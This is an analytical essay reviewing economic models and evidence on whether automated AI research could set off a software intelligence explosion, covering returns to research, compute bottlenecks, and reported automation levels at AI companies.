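Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI's chips for running models could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the daily work of 20 million researchers (with a range of 2 million to 200 million), compared with the thousands that leading developers now employ.

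The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power than today's systems, and that they would run on chips that now serve customers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought, warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, at least until they needed less computing power.

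Millions of automated researchers would find large ideas sooner. A developer could assign one in a hundred to approaches that almost nobody studies now, which is where Byrnes expects the decisive idea to be, although copies of one model might all overlook the same idea. Large gains would arrive more often, but each would stand out less because faster research also makes the trend steeper. Suppose AI systems triple the pace of algorithmic research, so that algorithms improve 27-fold a year instead of threefold. If hardware still grows fivefold, effective compute grows 135-fold a year, and a tenfold gain equals less than six months of progress instead of ten.

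Weak first versions would also improve faster. If research were ten times as fast, the thousandfold efficiency gap in Greenblatt's example would close in about seven and a half months instead of more than six years. The intermediate versions would still exist, but each might be the best available for only a few weeks.

Testing would speed up less. In the earlier timetable for one new method, the stages took 33 weeks with some overlap. If AI systems prepared every stage and analysed the results instantly, the computing before post-training would still take 132 days, including 87 for the frontier run.

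The effect on a developer's lead is harder to predict. Automated researchers don't change employers or gossip, so methods might leak less. But a rival with its own automated researchers would need fewer hints to work out what the leader had done.

### How a better system speeds up its successor

AI systems that help build better AI systems could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. In the usual economic model, a machine able to design better machines doesn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

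Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E the amount of research effort. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The return to research effort is λ. If λ is 1, twice as much effort produces twice as much progress, and if it is below 1, some researchers duplicate each other's work. The rate at which ideas get harder to find is β. Once AI systems do all the research, effort is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Substituting A for E and dividing by A gives:

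growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and if λ is smaller, progress slows down. Researchers often express this as a ratio, r = λ ÷ β, with 1 as the dividing line.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two cases with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find.

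#### What a sudden tenfold gain does

A sudden tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 10^(λ−β). With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, that is 10^0.2, or about 1.6. With λ at 0.7 it is 10^−0.3, or about 0.5, because ten times as many researchers can't make up for how much harder the remaining ideas are. The table shows efficiency in both cases, as a multiple of its starting level, for a developer whose software would initially improve at a threefold annual rate.

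| | λ = 1.2, no gain | λ = 1.2, tenfold gain | λ = 0.7, no gain | λ = 0.7, tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| After one year | 3.5 | 85 | 2.6 | 17 |
| After two years | 18 | 3,900 | 5.4 | 26 |

Over two years, the advantage from the gain grows from a factor of 10 to about 215 if λ is 1.2, but falls to less than 5 if λ is 0.7. In this sense, a one-time gain becomes a lasting acceleration only if λ is larger than β.

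The lead in months, however, never changes. Hardware is fixed, so the growth rate depends only on how good the software already is. A developer that gains a factor of ten moves ahead to a point it would otherwise have reached 20 months later if λ is 1.2, or 36 months later if λ is 0.7. If progress is accelerating, a constant lead in months becomes an ever larger lead in capability. The insight makes the acceleration happen sooner, but it would have happened anyway.

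This assumes that a large insight uses up good ideas as fast as many small improvements would. A new paradigm might instead create new easy improvements. If the remaining ideas were no harder to find after the gain than before, growth would be about 16 times as fast with λ at 1.2, and 5 times as fast with λ at 0.7. This is closer to what people who expect a sudden jump imagine. With λ at 0.7, though, growth would still slow down as researchers used up the new ideas.

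#### Steep progress without a jump

Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast an explosion could be, using average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the present pace, nine doublings take about 17 months and the last takes two weeks.

Efficiency would rise 512-fold in those 17 months, compared with about 14-fold at the original pace. Software would be nearly two years ahead of its old trend, although no single advance had to be larger than usual. AI Impacts would therefore not count this as a discontinuity. Eth and Davidson say their argument depends only on ordinary improvements that feed back into research, not on a discontinuity.

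If the developer released a model every six months, the last release in this period would reflect a roughly 50-fold gain in software efficiency over the one before. Customers and governments would see a jump, even though the developer's researchers, human or automated, had seen every level in between.

Progress can also be fast even when the feedback is too weak for an explosion. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

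### How well anyone knows the returns to research

r is estimated mostly by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The intervals around these values are wide. Only one lies entirely above 1, and another runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate of 0.8 for computer chess.

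Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in a field as a measure of research effort, which is a poor proxy if outsiders contributed many of the ideas. A bigger problem is that computing power grew quickly in the same years. If more hardware made some of the algorithmic gains possible, researchers get credit for progress they could not have made on fixed hardware, and the estimate of r is too high. The average λ of 1.40 may result from this, because it implies that doubling research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In other models of AI research, λ is assumed to be no higher than 1, so an explosion would require β to be less than 1.

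Gains that grow with computing power make the past an even less reliable guide. Forethought argues that they could change the estimate in either direction. Algorithms would have improved about half as fast if compute had stayed fixed, which suggests slower progress in a software explosion. But each increase in computing power may also make new improvements possible. An explosion that began when training runs used 10³² operations might produce many algorithms that would have been useless at 10²⁷, and past progress is weak evidence of how good those would be.

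*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs were getting larger. Apart from academics with small budgets, nobody had much reason to look for methods that only helped at a fixed size. If the amount of hardware stopped growing, automated researchers could search for methods that make better use of it. Still, this doesn't show how many such methods exist.

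### Whether experiments would run out of computing power

Millions of AI researchers would have many ideas to test but no additional chips to test them on. Their effect on progress would depend on how well better thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company with many more researchers can keep making progress with the same number of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon achieve little without more chips.

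In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company should use σ per cent more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

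The analysis has two versions. In the raw-compute version, a computing operation is equally useful to researchers however large the best models are. In the frontier-experiment version, useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, so the relevant quantity is research compute divided by training compute.

| | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
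| Range in other checks | 0.89 to 2.77 | −0.77 to 0.13 |
| Compute and researchers | Substitutes | Complements |
| Condition for an explosion | λ larger than β | β below zero |

The results are opposite because companies bought far more compute per employee as compute became cheaper, which looks like they were substituting it for labor. But frontier runs grew so fast that frontier-size experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still paid for them, which looks like they couldn't use labor instead.

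The last row matters most. If compute and researchers are complements, a software explosion needs a β below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Under the frontier-experiment version, automation would speed up research only until chips became the limit. A later tenfold insight would still help, but it would not set off an acceleration.

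Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. This assumption kept the number of frontier-sized experiments each company could run constant, even though they wanted to measure the effect of changes in that number. Epoch AI's later breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests that experiments and other research received about nine times as much as the final training runs. The results would be the same for any constant ratio, but they could differ if the ratio changed over time. The estimate of −0.10 is also impossible in their model, where σ can't be negative, though it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

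The raw-compute version has better data, but one of its checks gives 0.89, which narrowly misses the threshold. If that version described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

#### Making experiments cheaper

Eth and Davidson had already argued that limited compute would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion, because better algorithms make experiments need less compute too. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms make frontier training runs more effective. If useful experiments have to grow in step with those runs, better algorithms don't change how many experiments can be run. So the disagreement is more about how large a useful experiment has to be than about efficiency.

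Better extrapolation from small experiments would help under either version. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, they can run a thousand of them with the compute for one large run. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems extrapolate no better than people do. Chan and colleagues think better extrapolation is plausible, and cite the two scaling papers of 2020 and 2022 as evidence that researchers can already learn from small runs. But those papers also show how extrapolation can fail, since the 2020 rule was wrong at large budgets and developers took two years to correct it. Barnett's finding that many innovations took little compute to develop is stronger evidence that small runs can be enough, although he mostly left out later tests at large scale.

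Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence on compute is mixed and that an explosion is probably impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, propose measuring directly how much more research gets done when AI systems improve, which avoids having to choose a formula for how compute and researchers combine. They also suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers' answers from a few leading companies might be more informative than the 27 observations available now.

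### Long runs and the work left to people

A long training run becomes a bigger obstacle as everything else speeds up. In the example with nine doublings, a three-month run finishing at the end would be using methods about 15 times less efficient than the best then available. The developer could use part of each gain to shorten its runs, though each new model would then improve less. Or it could keep improving one model through post-training. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but know of no direct evidence on how far either could go.

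Data could also be a constraint. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. An AI system working on AI research can change a program, run it and see within hours whether it is better, but testing an idea in biology may require a slow and expensive experiment. A software explosion could therefore make AI systems far better at improving AI before it made them much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

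Tasks that AI systems can't do limit how much they can speed up research. Suppose people still do a tenth of the research work, they work no faster than before, and every project needs their part. Research can then be at most ten times as fast, however many AI researchers there are. The limit is higher if projects can partly avoid the human tasks. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), unlimited computing power would allow up to about 370 times as much research with people still doing a tenth of the work.

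Tadepalli derives two requirements for an explosion. AI systems have to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough, and the computing power needed to run them has to fall quickly enough, because otherwise a fixed number of chips is spread thinly over more and more tasks. Each requirement has a score that must exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for taking over tasks, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, but only 1.07 for reducing computing power. When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random over the range of published evidence, both scores exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases. He says this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

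The result that human tasks are the smaller problem is surprising, and it depends on a strong assumption. In the model, an AI system can do every task below a certain length and none above it, and each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. Tasks that are hard for reasons other than length, such as judging which research direction is worth a year of effort, might not follow this pattern. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so even scores far above 1 on both requirements would not answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

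#### Temporary spurts

AI systems will probably improve some parts of AI development much more than others. If the cost of training consists of two equal parts and AI research makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of imbalance to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the neglected part dominates the cost. Some improvements also have a low limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed.

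METR found signs of such a limit in an experiment where AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human programmers compete to train fastest. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors were still making progress at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about larger projects, but they suggest that millions of AI researchers might exhaust the easy improvements quickly and then slow down.

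A single insight could be especially important when AI systems do most AI research. Suppose people still do 5 per cent of the work because AI systems lack one ability, and this keeps research from going more than 20 times as fast as before. An insight that supplied the missing ability would remove that limit at once. The best system's general capability might barely change at first, so there would be no capability jump, but it could start growing much faster within weeks. This is Yudkowsky's example of the last missing ingredient, applied to the speed of research instead of the ability of one system.

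### How much AI research is already automated

The most detailed figures come from the companies, which have an interest in how advanced their systems appear. Most of the figures in this table were collected by Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Measure | Change or level | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | From a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
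| Share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | From about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff using Claude | About 4 times as high | Staff's own estimates |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models internally | 100 times as large after six months, as of July 2026 | OpenAI |
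| Productivity of technical workers using AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | Workers' own estimates, in a METR survey |

These figures measure different things, and none of them measures how fast AI is improving. Code is only one part of research, and some of the extra code may be work that nobody would have bothered with before. OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows that the company considers its coding models much more useful than it used to, but it has not said how small the initial share was.

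The 26 per cent figure is the closest to a measure of automated research. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 types of task, weighted them by the staff time they took, and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, or just over twice as fast under the more flexible assumptions in Tadepalli's model. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, because checking the AI's work takes time.

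Anthropic also tested judgment by comparing its researchers' decisions during projects with what Claude would have done. Its Mythos Preview model did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. The result is relevant to the claim that AI systems lack research taste, but Anthropic again ran the test itself.

Tests by people outside the companies are more mixed. An automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading AI conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. In a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, specialists rated AI-generated research ideas favorably compared with human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra, who made four attempts at fully autonomous research and found weaknesses in both choosing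 problems and carrying out the work. A METR study found that project maintainers would not accept many AI-written code changes that had passed a standard programming test.

Companies also report failures. OpenAI found that GPT-6 could not solve some debugging problems from the company's own research, although experienced researchers could solve them in hours or days.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

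Cunningham and colleagues use some of these reports to ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI systems improve by one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If each point adds at least 15 per cent to the company's research output, progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or hardware.

The threshold rests on the assumption that algorithms have been improving threefold a year while research inputs also tripled, so that 1 per cent more research yields 1 per cent better algorithms. It also uses an estimate, based on Epoch AI's data, that multiplying effective compute by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to the index. Each point must therefore add 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort for the loop to sustain itself.

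To see how close companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9 per cent to their productivity. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. With a twofold increase, the top of the range in METR's survey, each point would have added only about 4 per cent. The effect on total research effort would be even smaller, because staff time is only one input to research.

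The conclusion that the feedback is too weak depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows well. If algorithms have improved tenfold a year (Anson Ho's best guess) while research inputs tripled, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and the most generous estimate of the feedback exceeds it. If they have improved by 30 per cent a year, as Byrnes suggests for core algorithms, the threshold rises to 64 per cent, far above any estimate.

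Cunningham and colleagues also expect each point to become more valuable. GPT-1 and GPT-2 were no use for research, so the step between them helped researchers much less than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Chan and colleagues cite the same calculation but emphasize this trend more, and say that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The two groups disagree more about how far to extrapolate from a short and largely self-reported record than about the present.

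The capabilities index provides a partial check on whether automated research greatly speeds up AI progress, because if it does, new models should eventually score above the earlier trend. Research automation at Anthropic and OpenAI increased enormously in the year to September 2026, yet GPT-6 Astra was still close to the index's trend since 2024. Some of the effect may appear only in later models, since months pass between a research result and a release.
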